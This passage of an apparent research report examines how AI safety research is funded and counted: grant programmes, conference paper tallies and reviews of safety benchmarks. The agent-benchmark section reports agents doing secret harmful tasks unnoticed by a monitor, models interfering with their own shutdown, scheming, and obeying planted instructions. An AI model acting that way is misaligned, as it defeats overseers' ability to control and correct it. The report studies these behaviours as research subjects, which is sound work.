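| Statistics of feedback and correction | 2 | The data needed to learn people's honest preferences; whether further training can reliably correct bad behaviour |
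| Measurement of failures | 2 | The probability of very rare failures; models that can tell when someone is testing them |
| System design | 1 | An AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them |

Seven of the ten, those in the first three rows, mainly develop theory or statistical methods, in line with the agenda. Of the two on measurement, one is about failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch, and the other is about whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Both could make existing measures more valid, but neither is meant to improve a score on an existing benchmark.

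These ten are a sixth of the awards, and they are not a random sample. UK AISI picked its three examples to illustrate the range of the portfolio, and the others are known because an institution publicised them. None of the ten is mainly about complexity theory or cognitive science, although both are on the agenda and UK AISI says its 60 awards include cognitive science. The sample is enough to show that the project funded problems without ready benchmarks, but not to estimate what share of the money went to such problems.

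The programme may not continue in this form. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round that summer, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. UK AISI has since said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason, but Irving and other members of the team that ran the project have left to start Resolution, which may be part of the reason.

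Changes in funding do the most harm to fields that need years of groundwork. A complexity theorist who spends a year learning about AI safety needs some confidence that funding will last into the second and third years.

### What other funders ask for

In *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that Eric and Wendy Schmidt set up, treats measurement as a research problem. It asks for evaluations that measure the property they claim to measure, predict how a system will behave in use, and stay informative when developers train models to pass them. A study showing that a popular honesty test did not predict honest behaviour would serve the foundation's aims, even if it offered no better test.

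Schmidt Sciences also asks for research on collusion between AI agents and on failures that spread through networks of them. For scalable oversight, it specifically wants experiments. It argues that most earlier work was theoretical and that models are now capable enough for researchers to test the proposed methods. The Alignment Project, which Schmidt Sciences also supports, puts more emphasis on theory. A funder can sensibly support both, because experiments can test whether a method fails where theory suggests it might.

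UK AISI's Challenge Fund is more closely tied to immediate security needs. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, it offers £50,000 to £200,000 for work on problems such as cyberattacks, misuse and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Grant holders must report progress against financial and other performance metrics. This is a stronger demand for measurable results than any in the Alignment Project's criteria, although a metric could be as simple as finishing a study on time.

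The AI Safety Fund, run by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, also chose applied topics. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, after funding calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. One grant funds monitors that detect when an AI agent is scheming, and another funds software that detects biological threats. Researchers can usually test a detector by counting how many known examples it catches, so progress on these problems is measurable.

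Across the four programmes, the shorter and more applied calls fit the view that funders prefer measurable work, while the Alignment Project and Schmidt Sciences deliberately pay for some work on problems that lack good measures. But neither the Alignment Project's guidance nor the Schmidt agenda reserves a fixed sum for such problems, so proposals to study them compete with proposals whose results are easier to promise.

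Resolution's grant comes closer to a reserved fund for theory. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it will receive $108 million, plus another $52 million that depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs, not on benchmark scores. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, which would make it much larger than many of the research agendas in Arb Research's survey.

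Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research group Rethink Priorities, points out that many grantmakers already look for neglected technical research. He therefore concentrated on policy advocacy, which he thinks receives much less money. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that outside funders simply follow fashion and neglect important technical problems, but he did not compare technical problems with each other and allows that some may be underfunded.

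A funder that looks for neglected work may still fail to find it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in the first year. A grantmaker with that much to spend and little time has reason to make large grants to teams with a good record, because checking one such team takes less work than assessing 60 unknown ones. This would mainly favour established researchers, but it would often favour measurable problems too, since a team can build a record faster when success is easy to see.

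### Whether researchers follow the money

Even a perfect match between grants and research topics would not show that money determined what researchers chose to study. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 560 of the Alignment Project's 800 applicants proposed theory because they already worked on it. If reviewers had then picked 60 proposals at random, about 42 (70 percent) would have been theory proposals. The awards would look like a successful effort to promote theory, even though no applicant had changed topic and reviewers had no preference.

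Causation also runs in reverse, with funders taking their priorities from researchers. UK AISI says that some parts of its agenda, such as scalable oversight, are more detailed largely because its own teams and collaborators had worked on them. Schmidt Sciences consulted experts in universities, companies and non-profits before writing its agenda. The head of Redwood Research sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and AI control, which Redwood helped to pioneer, is one of the project's two goals. It is proper to take advice from people who know the subject, but it means that a funder's agenda partly reflects what researchers already wanted to do.

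Resolution's founders had worked on alignment theory long before Coefficient Giving offered them $160 million, so the grant cannot explain why they chose the subject, though it will let them hire dozens of colleagues. Whether this changes the direction of research depends on where those colleagues come from. A theorist who moves from another safety group leaves the total amount of theory unchanged, while a former interpretability researcher or a mathematician new to the field adds to it. Resolution worries that it may make experienced researchers harder for other groups to find.

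A third possibility is that something else influenced both researchers and funders at the same time. Resolution says that large-scale work on theory makes sense now that AI systems can make real progress in mathematics. If so, theory became more tractable just as its funding increased. Researchers who move into theory in 2026 may be responding to either change, so Resolution is a poor test of whether pay alone can redirect people.

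The Alignment Project offers somewhat better evidence, because it tried to attract people from outside the field. Its grant holders include Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economists who will apply the theory of incentives and information to AI, and Yonatan Kahn, who will use simulated data from particle physics to study how models learn. The grants plausibly brought some of this work into AI safety. These researchers are using tools they already have, which probably makes such a move cheaper than the changes of topic that Kyle Myers studied in medicine. But some of them might have taken up AI safety anyway, and it's impossible to tell which ones from the awards alone.

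UK AISI holds data that could help show whether funding changes what researchers study. Its first application form asked each applicant to choose an area of the agenda and list up to five earlier pieces of relevant work. An economist could use these records to count the applicants who proposed a subject they had not studied before. If many did, the funding call probably changed at least what people offered to work on. The economist would also need to read the proposals, because researchers can describe old work in new terms to suit a funder.

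The topics that rejected applicants go on to study would be even more informative. UK AISI turned down 41 of the 101 people it shortlisted. If 80 percent of the funded group and 30 percent of the rejected group were working on the problems they had proposed two years later, the grants would seem to matter a great deal. If the figures were 80 and 75 percent, most of the work would apparently have happened without the grants. With groups this small, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 20 percentage points, so the comparison could detect only a large effect.

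The funded proposals were presumably better than the rejected ones, and strong researchers may be more likely to continue without a grant. Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff would reduce this problem. OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution may have created a group just above the cutoff, because it pays for about 12 projects at the average grant size. If UK AISI funded proposals in order of merit, the last 12 were funded only because of the extra money. An economist could compare them with the next 12 on the list, although groups this small would reveal only a very large effect. UK AISI has not published the ranking needed for this comparison.

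The Challenge Fund tries to address the question in advance by asking for research that would not happen without its money. This is the right condition, but applicants have a reason to claim they meet it, and a funder cannot easily check.

Another test would follow researchers after a funder withdraws. If the Alignment Project does not fund another round, some of its grant holders will have to find other support when their money runs out. Those who go back to their old fields probably worked on AI safety because of the grant. It is harder to tell why others stay, because they may already have cared about the problem, or the grant may have paid for skills and contacts that make it easier to continue, as path dependence would predict. The test works best when a funder leaves for reasons unrelated to the research, such as a budget cut, because poor results would give researchers their own reason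 to leave.

Other funders may hide the effect of losing a grant by replacing the money. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters. If one of them left and FAR.AI kept the same research topics, the reason might only be that the others had paid more. An economist would need to follow each group's whole budget, including the grants that Coefficient Giving and other donors do not make public.

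## Counts of published safety papers

Papers are easier to track than budgets because conferences publish every paper they accept, with its authors and abstract. Several teams have used these records to see how safety research is divided among problems. Paper counts measure published work rather than money or hours, so a well-funded area can still have few papers.

### Safety papers at ten conferences

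The most detailed count, Silva's, covers 69,290 papers that ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted from 2020 to 2025. Silva sorted the papers by topic and method, mainly to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black people.

A language model read every title and abstract and classified each paper as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, with unclear cases counted as safety or ethics. Another version of the model then reread the 3,172 possible safety papers with longer instructions and removed those that treated safety as a side issue. This left 2,182 safety papers, each assigned to one of 19 main areas.

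The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of all accepted papers. Growth was especially fast between 2023 and 2024, when it rose from 160 to 580. In 2025 safety overtook ethics, which had 1,213 papers.

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72 percent of the safety papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a similar count on the forum LessWrong, found 2,328 safety papers at three of the same conferences from 2019 to 2026.

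| Area | Silva | *How much of ML research is about AI safety* |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 (34.9%) | 657 (28.2%) |
| Red-teaming | 422 (19.3%) | 286 (12.3%) |
| Alignment training | 398 (18.2%) | 457 (19.6%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 (5.8%) | 298 (12.8%) |
| Scalable oversight | 113 (5.2%) | 164 (7.0%) |
| Agent foundations | 37 (1.7%) | 27 (1.2%) |
| Multi-agent safety | 19 (0.9%) | 45 (1.9%) |
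| Scheming and deception | 14 (0.6%) | 34 (1.5%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 (0.5%) | 55 (2.4%) |
| Control | 2 (0.1%) | 9 (0.4%) |

Both counts show a few large areas and many very small ones. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the counts cover many of the same papers, use similar lists of areas and rely on models from the same developer, DeepSeek.

The mix of topics also changed as the field grew. In 2020, 56 percent of the safety papers Silva counted were about understanding models, mainly through interpretability. By 2025 that share had fallen to 33 percent, while the share about attacking or constraining models had risen from 18 to 60 percent. Even so, the number of papers on understanding models grew from about 19 to more than 400.

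Safety researchers mostly study models apart from the people who use them. Of their papers, 94 percent use automated scoring, 38 percent examine a model's internals and 21 percent design attacks. About 1 percent study people (roughly 24 papers in six years), 0.8 percent draw on systems in real use (roughly 17) and 0.4 percent audit a system (roughly 9). Among ethics papers, these last three shares are between 5 and 11 percent.

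The figure for automated scoring is hard to interpret because Silva gives no comparable figure for papers outside safety. Machine learning and language conferences published 97 percent of the safety papers, and automated scoring may be just as common in the other papers they accept. If so, safety researchers use it because they work in machine learning, and the figure is weak evidence about why they choose one safety problem over another.

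### How reliable the labels are

To check the labels, Silva had a model from a different developer reclassify samples of the papers. The two models' labels matched 98 percent of the time on whether a paper concerned safety or ethics, and 85 percent of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough for the paper to count.

Raw agreement can mislead when most answers are the same, because two models that answer yes to nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.89 for the first question but only 0.46 for the second. Kappa can understate agreement when one answer is much more common, and an alternative measure that avoids this problem gave 0.79 for the second question.

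One of the study's authors also read the papers on which the models disagreed, and sided with the study's label in 96 of 131 cases. When the models disagreed about how central the concern was, the author sided with the study in 29 of 34 cases. These checks can't catch papers that both models got wrong, and with only one human reader, it's unknown whether another person would have made the same choices.

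Labels of this quality are good enough for the large areas but may not be for the small ones. The models agreed on a paper's broad group of areas 85 percent of the time, but Silva does not report how often they agreed on the individual area. If the labels put 1 percent of safety papers in the wrong area, that would be 22 papers, more than the total for multi-agent safety. We can be confident that interpretability has far more papers than multi-agent safety, but not that multi-agent safety has 19 rather than 40.

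### Why an area can look emptier than it is

Silva's list of areas includes both methods, such as interpretability and red-teaming, and dangers, such as biorisk and scheming. A paper that uses interpretability to detect a scheming model fits two areas but counts toward only one.

Control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk have only 28 papers between them, and Silva concludes from this that catastrophic risks are almost absent from peer-reviewed safety research. The model could record a second area for each paper, but the published totals use only the first, so some papers about these risks are probably counted under interpretability or red-teaming instead.

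Titles and abstracts can also hide a paper's relevance. If a mathematician proves a result about when learning agents cooperate, and mentions AI safety only in the conclusion, a model that reads the abstract would probably classify the paper as general machine learning, which is where Silva puts learning theory. The criteria for interpretability are broader, since any general insight into how models reason counts as safety, even if it comes from a toy model. These counting rules therefore explain part of the gap between the 761 papers on interpretability and the 37 on agent foundations.

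The choice of conferences has a similar effect. Besides preprints and company reports, Silva leaves out workshops, journals and the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a new test for dangerous capabilities could easily appear. Safety researchers often release new work as preprints and blog posts, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, added preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to a collection of peer-reviewed safety papers to reduce this problem.

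A count of conference papers can be a poor measure of the effort in an area. Coefficient Giving and the Alignment Project already treat AI control as a priority, but it has only two papers in Silva's data, so someone who looked only at conference papers might conclude that it is neglected.

Companies' unpublished work also affects the counts for the largest areas. Arb Research estimates that alignment training has more than twice as many staff as interpretability, but Silva finds nearly twice as many papers on interpretability as on alignment training. This is probably because companies do much of the alignment training and may not want competitors to know how they do it.

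Conferences also reject most submissions. The three conferences in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* accept between 20 and 30 percent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers submit 100 red-teaming papers and 100 theory papers, and that reviewers accept 30 red-teaming papers but only 10 theory papers because theory is harder to check. The published record would show three times as much red-teaming as theory, although researchers had put the same effort into both. Reviewers' preferences would still affect the direction of research by discouraging people from writing more theory, but the count would exaggerate how far researchers had already moved toward red-teaming.

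These gaps are large, but they would have to be far larger to make the areas equal. If Silva had found every interpretability paper but only one in five on agent foundations, the true totals would be 761 and 185, and interpretability would still have about four times as many papers.

### What company and university researchers study

Companies and universities reward researchers differently, so comparing their papers could show whether commercial interests affect the choice of problems. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six leading American universities. A language model classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research.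 A company with half of a paper's authors got credit for half a paper.

The companies focused increasingly on alignment and on testing models, and less on biased behaviour in use. Most of the testing took place before release. In a rough check using AI models, only 15 to 35 percent of the testing papers dealt substantially with systems in use.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and known harms. The table shows how many papers covered six of these topics, and their share of each group's total output on generative AI.

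| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Medical settings | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive behaviour | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |

The eight topics in the search together account for 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers. Strauss and colleagues blame the low company figure on commercial incentives and on a focus on existential risk, which draws attention to models themselves rather than to how people use them. The breakdown by topic partly supports the commercial explanation. Companies publish a larger share of their papers than universities do on wrong answers, which customers notice and dislike, and a smaller share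 on misinformation, which mostly harms people other than the customers. In terms of Acemoglu's model, misinformation has the larger externality.

But universities don't sell chatbots, and they publish little on most of these topics too. For persuasion and addictive behaviour, their share is almost the same as the companies'. One reason could be that outsiders rarely see the companies' records of what users ask and how the systems respond. Without those records, a university researcher would find it hard to study whether chatbots make people dependent, however much a funder offered. The rival explanation, that researchers go where progress is possible, may therefore be right about individual choices here. If so, giving researchers access to the records might help more than giving them another grant.

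Universities may also follow the companies' lead. The average company paper on generative AI had 78 citations, compared with 22 for the average university paper, so academics who want readers have a reason to work on the same topics. We can't tell from citation counts whether academics choose their topics for that reason.

A low company count could also mean that companies study a harm but don't publish the results. Evidence that a product hurts its users could help people suing the company. Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, and Strauss and colleagues mention reports that it was holding back research for competitive reasons. Their data also exclude system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, and end in March 2025, so they do not cover the past year and a half of research.

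### How the definition changes what looks neglected

Strauss and colleagues count research on any stage of a product's life, including its effects on customers, as safety research. Silva uses a much narrower definition. Other researchers draw the boundary elsewhere, and these choices greatly affect which areas look crowded.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers from before November 2023, found by searching two academic databases for work on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The largest group of papers was about noise and outliers, for example when a blurred picture makes an image classifier fail. Most of these would not count as safety papers under Silva's definition. The smallest group covered undesirable behaviour by advanced agents, such as modifying themselves or resisting correction, and arguments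 about existential risk. Someone who believes those risks are the most important would find them neglected under either definition.

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) define safety broadly and argue that safety researchers overlook two harms to ordinary users, chatbot addiction and deskilling. Deskilling is the gradual loss of abilities that people stop practising because an AI system does the work. A keyword search of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 found 10 on cognitive and mental health. Over the full search period, 2022 to 2025, they found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

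By their definition, about 12 percent of the papers in 2025 were about safety, nearly twice Silva's figure. The definition includes false information and discrimination, the two largest topics in their count. Discrimination is the largest part of what Silva calls ethics.

| Count | What counts as safety | Largest areas | What looks neglected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva | Aligning, interpreting and securing highly capable systems | Interpretability, red-teaming, alignment training | Catastrophic risks, harm to Black people |
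| Strauss and colleagues | Reducing harm before or after release | Alignment and testing, among companies | Harms in everyday use |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Safety, robustness and alignment of AI in general | Noise and outliers | Undesirable behaviour by advanced agents |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | A wide range of harms, including bias and false information | False information, discrimination | Deskilling and addiction |

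None of Silva's 19 safety areas covers deskilling or addiction, so even a reader who checked every total would not notice that papers on them were missing. But anyone who looks for an empty category can find one. If a list divides safety research into 200 topics, most will have hardly any papers, and some should have none. This helps explain why three of these four studies found neglect in the areas their authors were already worried about. They may well be right to worry, but they need evidence about the harm itself, which an empty category doesn't provide.

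Chalkidis and Søgaard do offer such evidence. In one study they describe, doctors became worse at colonoscopies after regularly using an AI assistant. In another, MIT researchers worked with OpenAI to study nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users over four weeks. People who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, although lonely people may use it more. These studies also show that the conference count misses some research on the subject, which doctors and psychologists publish elsewhere. The gap is mainly among technical AI researchers, who could develop ways to change the products.

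Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that technical researchers avoid the subject because of regulation, company interests, industry influence over universities, and a preference for problems that are tangible and easy to make progress on. A violent message is visible in a single reply, so a researcher can collect examples and train a model to detect them. Deskilling develops over months, and measuring it means testing people repeatedly and comparing them with others who did the work themselves. This fits the view that measurable payoffs attract researchers, but Chalkidis and Søgaard say their list of causes relies heavily on their own perception.

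### Problems between safety and ethics

Some problems look neglected only because the relevant work has a different label. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race and none names Black communities. Silva points out that this is partly because the definition usually classifies research on social bias as ethics. But some of the ethics papers study side effects of safety measures, and find that filters for toxic language and some alignment training harm speakers of African American English. A funder who counted only safety papers would think that nobody had studied this problem. Researchers who build the filters may also miss this work if they read only safety papers.

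Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together, using 6,442 papers from 12 conferences. They found that 83 percent of collaborations were between authors from the same field. They also traced chains of co-authors, counting two people as one step apart if they had written a paper together. Among pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9 percent were connected within five steps, compared with the 21.5 percent that would have been connected if the labels "safety" and "ethics" had been assigned at random.

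The fields are therefore more separate than chance would produce, though the second difference is modest. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88 percent of the shortest chains between the fields, but this mostly reflects how all these researchers collaborate, since the figure is 86 percent when the labels are random. It is therefore weak evidence that contact depends on a few people, as Roytburg and Miller suggest. They do not compare safety and ethics with other neighbouring fields, which may be just as separate.

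Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score about 3,500 AI safety and ethics papers on how far they engaged with the other field and combined its ideas with their own. The model placed 95 percent in a category for papers that do little of either. Most specialised papers don't need to discuss a neighbouring field, so this isn't necessarily a fault in any one paper. The risk is that neither field takes up problems that need both kinds of expertise, such as a safety filter that misjudges a dialect. A doctoral student working on such a problem might need supervisors and reviewers from both fields, which would make the work harder.

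### Concentration, its causes and whether it is a mistake

The counts use different definitions, but all show that published safety research is concentrated in a few areas. Silva and *How much of ML research is about AI safety* both put agent foundations and multi-agent safety below 2 percent of safety papers. Strauss and colleagues, Chalkidis and Søgaard, and Silva all find little technical research on how AI affects the people who use it. Counting the missing preprints and company reports could change the shares a great deal, but probably not the overall pattern.

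Red-teaming and other work on attacking or constraining models expanded after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. From then on, companies needed safer chatbots, funders were giving more money, and any researcher could test a capable model cheaply. Each of these changes would have produced more red-teaming papers, so annual totals can't show how much each contributed to the concentration.

The papers' acknowledgements give some evidence about charitable funding. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts 120 papers that credit Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and 10 that credit the next philanthropic funder. But the share of safety papers linked to a specialist safety organisation or funder fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. The search missed some links because it covered a fixed list of organisations and only part of each paper, but the fall is probably too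 large for that to explain.

Specialist safety grants therefore can't have paid directly for most of the growth. The newcomers presumably had university salaries, general research grants or company jobs. They may still have followed rewards, such as citations and better job prospects, or chosen topics that specialist funders had made prominent. If so, a safety charity that changed its own grants would only indirectly influence most of the people who now write safety papers.

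A paper count also can't show whether the concentration is a mistake. That depends on V × Δp, the expected gain from adding researchers to each problem, and a count of past papers measures neither V nor Δp. The 423rd red-teaming paper may add less than the 20th on multi-agent safety because others have already tried the obvious ideas, or it may add more because it reports a flaw in a chatbot that millions of people use.

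Silva's data for six years include only one paper on biorisk, the danger that AI will help someone make a biological weapon. The low count may not mean that researchers are neglecting the subject. A detailed paper on how a model could help with such a weapon might be dangerous, so responsible researchers may share their results privately with companies and governments. For the same reason, a large number of public papers could be worse than one.

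## Reviews of safety benchmarks and their pull on research

Almost all published safety papers use automated scoring, and shared benchmarks let researchers compare scores. If benchmarks draw researchers towards the problems they cover, whoever decides what to benchmark influences the direction of the field. Researchers could also spend years improving their scores with little effect on harm if the scores don't track safety.

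### What safety benchmarks test

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, using a broad definition of safety that includes bias and toxic language. They found that 170 (81 percent) test only for known risks that the designer defined in advance, with fixed triggers such as a list of jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new examples of a familiar kind of failure, for instance by using a program to reword a prompt until the model fails. Five cover problems known from other parts of machine learning, such as errors on data unlike the training data. Only two search for kinds of failure that nobody has predicted, such as herd behaviour among interacting models.

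The 81 percent is partly due to the nature of benchmarks, since a fixed set of tasks can test only for things its designer thought of. Researchers who want to find unknown failures may use other methods, such as open-ended red-teaming, so the figure is weak evidence that researchers ignore unknown risks. It is better evidence of what a field would miss if it relied on benchmarks alone. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative.

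The way the benchmarks score models is a more serious problem. In 79 percent, the main or only result is a pass or fail rate, and 68 percent test a single exchange instead of a longer conversation. A simple failure rate counts a rude joke as much as instructions for a weapon, and only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harm. Of those, 14 give a principled reason for their scale.

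Failure rates also leave out how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues show how to correct for this with an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of those involving hate. In a sample of real chatbot conversations, about 5 in 10,000 requests concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 concerned hate. Multiplying the share of requests the model answers by how common they are gives:

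- Self-harm: 0.022 × 0.0005 = 0.000011, or about one request in 90,000
- Hate: 0.049 × 0.0014 = 0.000069, or about one request in 15,000

The two refusal rates look almost the same, but the model would fail about six times as often on hate in ordinary use. Someone choosing between the two problems would still need to know how much harm each failure does.

### Benchmarks for AI agents

As well as answering questions, an AI agent can take actions such as sending emails, running code or moving money. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, found 40 benchmarks that test whether agents behave safely, up from two in 2023. The table sorts the benchmarks by main risk, and some appear in two rows.

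| Risk | Benchmarks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents interacting | 9 | Agents collude to commit fraud |
| Memory | 7 | False records planted by an attacker change what the agent does later |
| Autonomy and control | 6 | An agent sabotages its task or resists shutdown |
| Privacy | 6 | An agent sends private data to the wrong person |
| Planted instructions | 5 | An agent obeys a command hidden in a web page |
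| Misuse of tools | 5 | An agent deletes the wrong file |
| Direct misuse | 4 | An agent carries out a harmful request |
| Misaligned goals | 4 | An agent breaks a rule to reach a target |
| Surroundings | 3 | A household robot causes an accident |
| Robustness | 0 | An agent behaves unsafely after a small change in wording |

Multi-agent safety has the most benchmarks here, although it makes up less than 1 percent of the safety papers in Silva's count. The two differ partly because Li and colleagues include preprints. Only two of the nine multi-agent benchmarks and one of the six on autonomy and control had passed peer review by early 2026, so a count of conference papers would miss most of them.

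All six benchmarks on autonomy and control date from 2025 or 2026. One, SHADE-Arena, gives an agent an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and tests whether it can do both without a monitor noticing. Another tested in more than 100,000 trials whether 13 models would interfere with their own shutdown, and Grok 4 did so in 97 percent of its trials. In a third, agents' scheming depended heavily on the set-up, since removing a single tool cut it from 59 percent of cases to 3 percent.

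This growth is evidence that the neglect is not permanent. Within about two years, researchers developed tests for problems that critics of the field often call too speculative to measure. The problems may still have too few researchers, since six benchmarks are little indication of how many people are working on solutions.

The counts also make some areas look better covered than they are. All nine multi-agent benchmarks run in a sandbox, an artificial environment cut off from real systems, and give the agents only a limited set of tools. All six memory benchmarks involve an attacker, and none tests what happens when an agent loses a safety instruction by accident. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so software summarises the earlier part of a long task and may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents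 took destructive actions after losing instructions this way.

A researcher could easily test for this by giving an agent an instruction, making the task long enough to trigger a summary, and checking whether the agent still obeys the instruction. So difficulty of measurement probably doesn't explain why there is no benchmark. Researchers who came from computer security may have been used to looking for attackers, or the problem may have been too new.

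Li and colleagues also checked whether different benchmarks agree about which models are safest. They ran 12 models on four benchmarks covering three risks and ranked the models on each. Agreement between the four rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10. Identical rankings would score 1, and unrelated rankings would average about 0.25. Grok 4.20, for example, was the most likely to carry out harmful requests but the best at resisting planted instructions on the AgentDojo benchmark.

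Some disagreement is natural, because a model can be good at avoiding one danger and bad at avoiding another. Disagreement between two benchmarks for the same danger is more surprising. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed planted instructions in all or nearly all tests on AgentDojo and in none on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues attribute the AgentDojo result to capable agents following every instruction they see. The result needs replication before anyone relies on it, because reading the AgentDojo scores the other way round would turn the strongest disagreement between any two of the benchmarks into agreement. If the result holds, a funder who pays for better scores on one benchmark can't assume that models will improve on another, even when both have the same purpose.

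### Whether the scores measure safety or capability

A safety score can also rise for reasons unrelated to safety research. Safetywashing means presenting general improvement in AI capability as progress in safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a way to find benchmarks that make this easy:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as school mathematics and medical exam questions.
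2. They put the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. This sum is each model's capability score, and it captured about 71 percent of the variation in the test results.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and again by each safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

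A correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order on capability and safety. With five models, swapping the last two in one ranking would lower the correlation to 0.9. A negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
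| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user wants | −0.67 |

For comparison, the general ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. The first three benchmarks correlate strongly enough with general ability that they could be counted as tests of it. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined have this problem. A company could have raised its score on any of the three by training a larger model, without doing any safety research.

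A property can be important even when the correlation is high. A model that recognises moral norms may well be safer than one that doesn't. But if the next model will have the property anyway, ten more safety researchers would add little, so Δp is small. Ren and colleagues therefore advise researchers to work on problems that will remain as models grow. This is good advice as long as the trend continues, but a correlation among existing models doesn't guarantee that it will.

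Sometimes a different measure solves the problem. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. The Brier score, one measure of calibration, also rewards a model for getting more answers right, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.96. A measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.20. Both are in common use, but researchers who compare models by Brier score could mistake a more accurate model for a better calibrated one.

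The method is less convincing for scalable oversight. Ren and colleagues examined two sets of difficult questions used in oversight experiments and found that scores on them had correlations of 0.78 and 0.89 with capability. This is expected, since more capable models answer difficult questions better. But an oversight experiment can compare the same people and models with and without a new supervision technique, and the difference need not follow capability in the same way. The correlations are a good reason not to treat raw scores on these questions as safety results, but they don't show that the experiments are useless.

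Ren and colleagues suggest that researchers may present capability work as safety work to attract grants, but they do not estimate how often this happens. The suggestion is plausible because funders want measurable results.

These correlations are dated, since they describe models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3. Some newer benchmarks for agents show the opposite pattern. Li and colleagues report that more capable agents misbehaved more on average in one test of misaligned behaviour, and that larger models were often easier to manipulate in a test of groups of agents. A company can't improve its scores on such tests just by training a bigger model.

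The newer benchmarks can also mislead by making weak agents look safe. On the WASP benchmark, planted instructions got agents to start doing what the attacker wanted in up to 86 percent of cases, but the agents often lacked the skill to finish. The WASP paper calls this "security by incompetence". In addition, 24 of the 40 agent benchmarks do not measure whether the agent can still do useful work, so a system that refused every request would look very safe on many of them.

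### How a funder brought benchmarking into AI

Benchmarks became important in AI partly because a funder wanted to know what it was getting for its money. Koch and Peterson (2024) trace this history in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, using interviews and archives. From the 1960s DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency and the main funder of American AI research, gave a few leading researchers large grants with few conditions. Those researchers also helped plan what the agency would fund next. By the 1980s some DARPA programme managers lacked the expertise to judge the work, and relied on how confident a speaker seemed and how other grant holders reacted.

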